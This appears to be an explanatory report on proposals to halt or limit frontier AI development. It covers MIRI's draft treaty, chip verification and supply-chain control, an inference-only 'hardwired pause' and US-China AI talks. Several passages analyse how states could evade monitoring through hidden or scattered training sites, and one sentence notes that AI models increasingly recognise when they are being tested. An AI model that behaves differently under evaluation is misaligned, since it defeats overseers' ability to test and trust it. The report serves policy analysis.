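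| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after 3 years | After 5 years | Time 16 H100s would then need to match the original ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (illustrative) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 23 days |
| 3× | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |
| 4× | 6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 17 hours |

At the middle rate, the technical body would have to lower the ceiling to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to hold capability constant. That is below the original threshold for monitoring. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to matter, and the drafters doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

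Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also cites evidence that the benefit of several major improvements depends on the size of the training run, so a rate measured on large models may not hold for a small hidden cluster.

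MIRI published the draft about a year ago. If training efficiency triples each year, developers can now achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP roughly what DeepSeek-V3's developers achieved with 3 × 10²⁴. Governments that adopted the text unchanged today would therefore accept a weaker limit than MIRI proposed.

### Limits on research

To slow this erosion, the treaty would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

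Scher expects a research ban to cut frontier AI research effort to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, which is a strong assumption, efficiency would improve threefold in ten years instead of nearly 60,000-fold. The treaty's lifespan therefore depends much more on the research ban than on the exact training limit.

The research ban is also the hardest part to enforce, because useful research can need very little compute. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100s for about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The treaty lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without registering them, so a researcher could do banned research on legally owned chips.

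Scher replies that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters, which are easier to find. Scher also argues that inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve, so anyone who used a secret discovery on registered chips would risk exposure. Neither reply helps much against a state that has both secret researchers and a secret data centre.

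### Inspections, air strikes and outsiders

Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state cannot refuse such an inspection. No member of that convention has yet requested one.

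The draft treaty has a large gap in its enforcement. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. Either country could also block a finding that it had violated the treaty. The two would have to rely on their own spies and satellites to watch each other, and to support this, the treaty gives both countries all of the technical body's data.

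If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could take "Protective Actions". It would normally try sanctions and visa bans first. As a last resort, it could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, whether or not the offender had joined the treaty. The member would have to explain its purpose publicly, stop when the threat was gone and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

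The drafters cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent and argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. The threat might well deter a small state. But the two states most able to build superintelligence are both nuclear powers, and a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed could hardly be counted on to keep a promise not to retaliate.

States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent supervised chips in member countries. As with the ozone treaty, staying out would put a state at a disadvantage. Leaving would be harder still, because a state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters, and other members could still attack any project to build superintelligence afterwards. The drafters considered letting the United States and China install switches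 to disable each other's chips, which would make withdrawal less dangerous, but did not include the switches in the text.

### Checking chips and models

Most of the treaty's verification methods draw on earlier work, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The survey covers how one government could locate another's chips, check what those chips are doing and test the resulting models.

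Inspectors could locate chips by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips could also be located remotely by having each one respond to signals from several servers around the world, as the delays would show roughly where it was. Each chip would need a secret digital key that nobody can extract, because a cheat with the key could make another device respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect such a key from a determined state.

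Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to rule out a large training run. One method is for the operator to log what each chip has done and for inspectors to repeat a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. The log has to be almost complete, because a banned run could take up little of a data centre's time. At the rate of work assumed above, 10,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. A banned run would fit into 4% of that time, so inspectors would have to confirm what the chips did for more than 96% of it.

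Restricting the connections between chips could limit training without inspectors having to look at any code. During training, chips constantly exchange many corrections to the model, whereas a chip answering a user's question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still run text models but could not easily train a large model together. However, a single group of 128 could reach MIRI's ceiling alone in about three months, so the treaty would need smaller groups or additional checks. Slow connections might also prevent permitted work with images and video. Chips that can run models but not train them would avoid some of these problems.

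Power use is a less reliable guide, because an operator could disguise training as ordinary use by running it slightly more slowly. A stronger option is to seal each chip in a box with a second, simpler processor that monitors the chip and destroys it if anyone tampers with the box. Both governments would have to believe that nobody had built a secret way around the monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart propose testing models inside a protected area of a chip that accepts only code approved by both sides. This would let the developer keep the model secret and the tester keep the questions secret. The chip would also confirm that the tested model is the one the developer trained or uses. But even an authentic test depends on good questions, and Scher warns that AI models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

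### Checking research

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research. He relies mainly on intelligence work and whistleblowers to find secret projects. Governments could reward whistleblowers with money and offer them asylum. Inspectors could also interview researchers. The treaty proposal estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. At known companies, AI tools could check code for banned experiments and alert a human inspector only when they found something suspicious.

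These methods become much weaker if AI systems take over the research. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need computers but hardly any scientists, so inspectors would have far fewer people to interview and far fewer who might leak information. The treaty's drafters wanted governments to stop before that point. They wrote that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If that is no longer true, inspectors also have to check what existing models are working on.

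Methods that depend on people are mostly available now, while those that depend on secure hardware mostly are not.

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Ready |
| Inspectors and cameras at declared data centres | Ready, if governments grant access |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Possible with small changes to existing equipment |
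| AI review of research code | Similar tools look for bugs; nobody has made them secure enough for a treaty |
| Secure testing of another country's model | Basic versions are close, but may not withstand attacks by states |
| Sealed monitoring processor beside each chip | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install |
| Chips that securely report their location | At least two years |
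| Repeating work in a jointly trusted data centre | Needs a facility that both sides believe cannot leak secrets |

Several of these time estimates date from 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring inside chips and still expected it to take two to five years to develop.

### Hidden sites and scattered training

A government could obey the rules at its declared data centres and break them at secret ones. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for the research ban, and they threaten the training limits too. The treaty's drafters estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips.

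AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the optimistic case that inspectors who work alongside a company's staff, examine its hardware and question its employees could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. This is convincing for sites that inspectors know about. For other sites, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Tracking does little about chips that are already hidden, but chips usually last only a few years, so a secret stock would shrink if its owner could not replace it.

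A cheat could also spread a training run over many small sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would have about as much computing power as one cluster of 1,000. Even at a tenth of normal efficiency, together they could reach the ceiling in about four months. This would be illegal, because the treaty counts chips as one cluster if they work together, but none of the sites would look unusual. The drafters therefore also want to ban research on this kind of training. Scher and Thiergart expect the methods to improve if research continues, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

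### Surveillance of researchers

The treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers in other countries and track where they work. Scher's list of options goes further and includes monitoring software on work computers, secure offices that ban phones, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He acknowledges that governments could use such powers for political repression.

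Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far off or impossible will see only the surveillance. Automated checks would spare honest researchers some of the intrusion, but a government could later use the same software to look for something else.

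### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is that inspections reveal secrets as well as violations. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security magazine War on the Rocks, that better technology can make this problem worse, although the trade-off seems to call for it. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a much easier bargain than MIRI's, in which the United States and China would go on developing AI but declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them.

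Even then, he says, a monitor would want to know how many chips a country has, how they connect and how busy they are. These facts also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites serve its armed forces. A government that fears this will restrict the data, which leaves its rival less certain that the government is complying. Better AI tools can recover some of that certainty, but they can also extract more secrets from the same records, including those collected years earlier, so the government may restrict its data further. Opponents of the agreement can cite the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which would reveal even more.

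Daley's example is the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Experts could estimate what inspectors might miss, but how much risk to accept was a political decision. The governments also had other disagreements, and they eventually left underground tests out of the treaty.

Daley's partial remedy is to design each verification method to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, and to let the inspected country check what the other side has collected. Restricting the connections between chips comes fairly close to this, since inspectors look at cables and not at code. He thinks no one has yet shown that a whole system could work this way against a hostile state. He also wants the two sides to test methods together before they negotiate, to make it harder for critics to invent new technical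 objections whenever a deal is near.

A complete halt would ease part of the problem, because companies that no longer train frontier models have fewer new secrets to protect. But it would make another part worse. The treaty gathers a country's chips at declared sites and sets out when other countries may bomb those sites, so the register would also serve as a list of targets. The Soviet Union had a similar fear about nuclear inspectors in 1946.

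### A treaty that waits for danger signs

In late 2024 campaigners proposed a milder agreement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would let AI development continue for now. They would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once national AI safety institutes, which test models for governments, decided that AI was too close to loss of control. A developer could still continue if it showed a regulator that its model's risk of causing loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a level the campaigners take from nuclear reactors.

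This would be much easier to sign. Governments would not have to agree about the danger first, because a sceptical government would expect the halt never to come. It would also place very little burden on signatories before a halt, and specialised systems could continue even afterwards.

Recognising when to stop would be difficult. Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of an AI system anywhere near precisely enough to identify a risk of 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. The government whose companies were ahead would have the strongest reason to dispute any warning. Scher and colleagues also object that developers could pass the danger point before anyone noticed. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control every copy of it as well as the training of new models.

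Members would also need a working inspection system on the day the halt began. MIRI's draft allows 120 days for registering chips, and even that assumes that governments have prepared in advance. A conditional treaty would therefore have to include chip registration and inspections from the start, while development continued, and governments that would have joined because it required little of them might then refuse.

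## Control of the AI chip supply

Both MIRI's treaty and the conditional one depend on governments knowing who has AI chips. Governments have a better chance of controlling chips than anything else that goes into AI. Advanced chips are expensive physical goods, and nearly all of them pass through a few companies in the United States and places friendly to it, whereas trained models and training methods are information that people can easily copy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to stay ahead, and some researchers want to use the same control to make AI safer.

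### From design to finished chip

Nvidia and its competitors design AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. A final step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory.

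| Step | Main companies | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML, the only maker, with mirrors from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Japan, Germany |
| Light-sensitive coatings (photoresist) | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC, which makes almost all of them | Taiwan |
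| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | Taiwan |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor and even halt production. The EUV machines are especially easy to track because, as *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, points out, a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. The factories are also hard to copy. *Systematically dismantle the compute supply chain*, an essay that argues for closing them, notes that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the company's chips.

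If a government restricted advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, it would affect little besides AI, whereas shutting down advanced processor lines would also cut off the phone industry. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). Most of the other processors go into products such as phones and laptops.

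### What the Netherlands and Japan could withhold

The campaign group PauseAI explains in *Building the Pause Button* that the Dutch government requires a permit for every EUV machine ASML exports. By refusing permits, the government could stop any country, including the United States, from adding much capacity to make advanced chips. The full effect would take years because factories would keep using the machines they have, though ASML could speed this up by refusing to service those machines. PauseAI adds that the machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan.

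The EU has a common list of goods that need export licences, but its members decide on individual applications. The choice would therefore belong mostly to the Netherlands and, for Zeiss's mirrors, to Germany. The United States could also limit the Dutch government's freedom to decide, because ASML's EUV light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, which gives Washington a way to apply American export rules to the machines.

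Japanese export restrictions could take effect faster, because factories use up wafers and photoresist every day and photoresist keeps for only months. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chipmaking chemicals that South Korean companies depended on. The South Korean government responded by funding domestic alternatives, so a supplier that uses such a threat may have less leverage the next time.

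Either country could also promise supplies to buyers that accept inspections. Neither could run a frontier AI industry from its own factories today, so their influence comes from what others need from them.

### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories produce chips, as Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* describes. The factory rules would have achieved little if China could buy the same equipment elsewhere. In 2023, after American pressure, Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under export licensing. The Netherlands, which had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, began to require licences for the most advanced older-generation machines.

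Chinese companies found several ways around the chip rules. Some ordered chips through foreign affiliates until the US government stopped this in 2023, and many then rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Others bought smuggled chips.

The US government has also reversed its decisions about which chips can be sold to China. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the Biden administration's limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China and then allowed it again (Phenomenal World, 2025). A Chinese company could reasonably decide to buy whatever chips are available while it can.

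A new American rule to stop this renting came into force on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to customers from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

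The rule covers chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that starts renting that much power to a Chinese company needs a licence, even for chips it bought years ago. Data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

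Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, 750 H100s would take about 15 days to reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but more than four years to reach 10²⁶. The American limit is therefore far too loose for MIRI's purposes, though it makes frontier training difficult. A Chinese company could rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators, but if it combined those chips for one training run, the operators' data centres might count as linked, and the rule treats linked data centres as one.

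The rule is meant to restrain China, but it would also be useful to a safety agreement. It requires suppliers worldwide to find out who uses large clusters, which an inspectorate would also need to know. However, it doesn't limit training by American companies, which run the clusters that matter most.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. No EU member signed, not even the Netherlands, which had attended the coalition's first meeting and is home to the only maker of EUV machines. Taiwan, where the main manufacturer of AI chips is based, did not sign either.

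The State Department's text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared endeavour. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", the US government's new name for the whole field. The signatories reaffirm that they should cooperate to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", and plan five working groups on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience.

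None of these subjects is a limit on AI development. But the participants are starting to enforce rules jointly and agree on what to protect, which such a limit would require. If they later agreed that some AI was too dangerous to build, they would already have officials who work together on chips.

The coalition's members do not have unrestricted access to American chips. One day after the signing, Washington released the November rule, which requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore and the Emirates. The rule also prevents Israeli chip designers from qualifying as "authorized", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so some will find it harder to have their chips made. Partner governments treated this way may hesitate to let Washington manage a safety regime on their behalf.

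### Chips in exchange for safety rules

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024 that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply to spread safety rules. He called the idea "Chips for Peace", after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civil nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and acting together so that outsiders could not undercut them.

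The second commitment gives poorer states a reason to join, and the third uses export controls to discourage states from staying out. This combination resembles the ozone treaty, which paired a fund with trade restrictions. Chips would be a stronger incentive than the ozone fund if AI became as important to economic growth as its developers expect.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes stricter control of the chip supply. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models together in one large public-private project. Access to chips would be the main reason for countries to take part in either arrangement.

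Both schemes work best on countries that cannot make their own chips, such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia. China could join, but it would be accepting rules its main rival wrote. The United States needs no one's permission to buy Nvidia's chips, so the schemes restrain it only as far as it chooses to regulate itself.

### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a limit that would bind the United States as well. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make only inference chips, which run existing models. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. They assume that the United States and China would both want the pause if each could check on the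 other.

Using a finished model, called inference, is simpler than training one. The chip runs a user's question through a series of multiplications with the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. During training, chips must also work out how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors, store the new weights and repeat the process. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that chips used for training need a large shared memory and fast connections because each step depends on results from every chip.

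An inference-only chip would omit or restrict operations needed only for training. It could also be limited to running models that had passed a safety test. Three of the researchers explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the most secure type has the weights of one approved model built permanently into its circuits. Nobody can train on such a chip because nobody can change the weights.

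The start-up Taalas already sells a simple version, a chip with a small Llama model built in. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) puts its performance at ten times that of an ordinary AI chip. AMD bought the company in August, according to a report cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). To change the model, Taalas alters only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers, which takes about two months, according to *AI baked into silicon*. But the built-in model has 8 billion weights, and frontier models may have more than a hundred times as many, so they would probably need many of these chips working together.

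#### Existing chips

Factories would need time to switch, and meanwhile data centres would still hold millions of chips that can train AI models. The researchers want governments to register nearly all of these chips, check that they are used only for inference, and retire them as the new chips arrive. Fithian thinks governments could find most of them through sales records and tax returns, since a business that spends $10 million on computers will normally want to deduct the cost. This should work well for chips owned by ordinary companies but not for smuggled or secret military chips.

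The checks on existing chips are less ready than the paperwork. Fithian admits that the tools are still in development. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against devoting most technical and political effort to them. The main alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder but lets some useful training continue. The researchers' proposed "scientific preserves", where scientists could use training chips openly under international supervision, would also need such checks.

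If neither government trusted the checks, both could switch off their chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats this as a last resort because it would also end the income from inference. That loss would shrink as inference-only chips replaced the old ones, so the riskiest period would be the first few years.

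#### The cost

The researchers expect the economy to keep most of the benefits of AI, because people could go on using current models. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis similarly predicted that a pause in general would not slow growth materially (L.A. Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Investors were more worried, and Nvidia's shares fell by 3% and Intel's by 6% on the first trading day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

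A pause would make hardwired chips more attractive, since at present a better model may appear soon after a company has built the old one into silicon. It would also protect the developers of the approved models from new competitors, so the researchers want regulation to keep those developers from exploiting their position. They acknowledge that a pause would also make people wait longer for any benefits of the next models.

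#### Can governments separate training from inference?

Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centres, has said people should stop talking about training versus inference because OpenAI now trains its models almost constantly. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that OpenAI used to stop training a model at a certain point.

Training and inference overlap most in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Making the attempts is inference, and it often takes much of the computing. A developer could run the attempts on inference-only chips and use a smaller hidden cluster to update the weights. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the consequences of the shift towards inference depend on whether developers use inference to serve customers or as part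 of training.

Chips with built-in weights would largely close this gap, because every update changes the model and the chips would still run the old one. Chips that lack some training operations would close it only if they also blocked unapproved models. Neither type would stop an approved model from doing AI research. Scher notes that such research takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost all the relevant clusters to rule it out.

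### How long the pause could last

The researchers' best argument about enforcement rests on the scale of frontier training. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who broke the rules to train a much better model would need even more chips and would have to disguise their use throughout the training.

But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. The table shows how many chips a cheat would have to run for a year to do ten times as much computing as Astra's training used, or the equivalent with better algorithms. It takes Fithian's figures as 100,000 chips for five months. The second column uses the estimate from MIRI's treaty that efficiency triples each year, and the third uses an invented slower rate.

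| Years into the pause | Chips needed if efficiency triples yearly | Chips needed if it rises by half yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 417,000 | 417,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 123,000 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 55,000 |
| 10 | 7 | 7,000 |

At the faster rate, a ten-year pause would fail well before its end. At the slower rate it might last, since intelligence services can probably find a site with 7,000 chips. The researchers acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The pause would itself slow those gains by leaving fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much. A ban on some research, as in MIRI's draft, may therefore be necessary too.

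*Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on MIRI's treaty from If Anyone Builds It, points out that hidden chips would wear out within a few years, while a chip factory can keep producing for much longer. Governments should therefore worry more about one secret factory than about a secret store of chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today because they would have to be so large and complex.

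MIRI's highest estimate of smuggled chips in China is a million H100s, which is more than the table's starting figure, although H100s are slower than newer chips. The owners would have to bring many of the smuggled chips together to train one model. A million H100s would draw about 700 megawatts before cooling, as much as a medium-sized power station produces, and intelligence services would probably notice.

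### China's own chips

China is the only country outside the American-led supply chain that might eventually replace it. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign parts. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Huawei does not plan to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027. IFP put China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of American output in 2025 and forecast 1–2% for 2026. The percentage can fall even while Chinese production grows, because American companies are expanding so quickly.

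Despite these numbers, China may still be able to train good models. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. China could therefore fall further behind if American companies released less for it to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own and probably keep its lead.

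Export controls may also be helping Chinese chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that chip production in China sped up alongside American controls. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese AI companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers. If those suppliers catch up, the control over chips that the safety proposals rely on will disappear. An overt Chinese effort to build a complete supply chain would take many years, but it could succeed during a pause, which would also last many years.

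### What China would gain

Controls that exist to keep China behind give it little reason to cooperate. In November Beijing threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If Washington proposed to freeze AI development while keeping those restrictions, Chinese leaders could suspect it of trying to make the American lead permanent, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan.

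Supporters of the controls reply that China will not agree to a pause unless the United States has something to bargain with, and that the shortage of chips makes a deal more valuable to China. This is plausible, but it works only if Washington is willing to relax the controls in return. So far it has presented them as protection for national security rather than as something to negotiate over.

The hardwired pause is fairer than export controls because Nvidia would have to stop making training chips for American customers too. But at the start American companies would still have better models and many more of the old chips. Both governments would have to agree on a schedule for retiring those chips, though any schedule would favour someone.

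China could also help enforce the pause. The researchers suggest controlling refined rare earths as well as lithography machines, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. It has already used similar materials as leverage, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and later suspending the ban. If each side controlled something that the other needed to restart production, China would not have to rely entirely on American promises.

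Halting production of training chips would also make an agreement more stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that during a hypothetical pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, their stocks of computing power would keep growing even if both complied. Either could then break out faster than before, leaving the other less time to respond. If factories made only inference chips, this growth would add little to either country's ability to train models.

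Washington could offer to sell China inference-only chips in return for its participation. The chips would give China the economic benefits of AI sooner than its own factories could, and would be of little use for catching up in training. The dispute over the H20 suggests this would be hard in practice. The H20 was much better at inference than at training, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that this made it dangerous to sell, because China's inference capacity was becoming a strategic advantage. American officials who accept that argument would also object to exporting inference-only chips.

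## The US-China dialogue on super intelligence

The United States and China would have to negotiate about AI before they could trade chips for restraint. Since 2024 they have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. But they have not agreed to limit the AI that either country builds.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The White House announced the agreement, and an official Chinese summary made the same point, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva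 that May, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions.

The promise is narrow because either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. A leader with only minutes to decide might accept the recommendation, and no outside inspector could check how much the leader relied on it. However, leaders have little reason to break the promise, because hardly any would want to hand over such a decision to AI.

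Donald Trump's administration at first showed little interest in talking to China about AI. In May 2026, alarmed by recent advances, it began discussing a communication channel, a move that the Los Angeles Times' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* (2026) called "a dramatic reversal". After Trump met Xi in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed the leaders' agreement to hold a dialogue between governments.

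Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced two written commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term super intelligence, or SI, where the Chinese text uses AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference in names matters little, but the two governments will have to agree on what counts as an incident.

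The trade results of the same visit were much more specific. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints much of the White House fact sheet, lists recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. China will also import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. Observers can later check whether China imported that much coal, but the passage on AI contains no quantities, and its only deadline is for the next round of talks, in November.

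In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use that round to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

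Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters account of the interview. In Xinhua's more general account of the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Korea Times reported that Trump said he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good.

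If Bessent's account is accurate, this promise covers far more than the nuclear one, but it is also vaguer. A person who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is "involved" in each decision but has little control over it. The governments would also need to define which military actions count as major.

| Subject | Position after the Shenzhen meeting |
|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Agreed in 2024, according to both governments |
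| Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Agreed, with a round planned for November |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed in principle |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expects it |
| Limits on chips, training or capabilities | None announced |
| Inspections | None announced |

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They may spend much of their time there on trade, because the tariff cuts are not final and the truce in their trade war expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

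### What an incident channel needs

The September announcement left out most of the details the channel would need to work. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) pointed out that the White House did not say which officials would run it or what kinds of incident it would be used for. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) added that the channel had no start date and that nobody had said what information the two sides would share.

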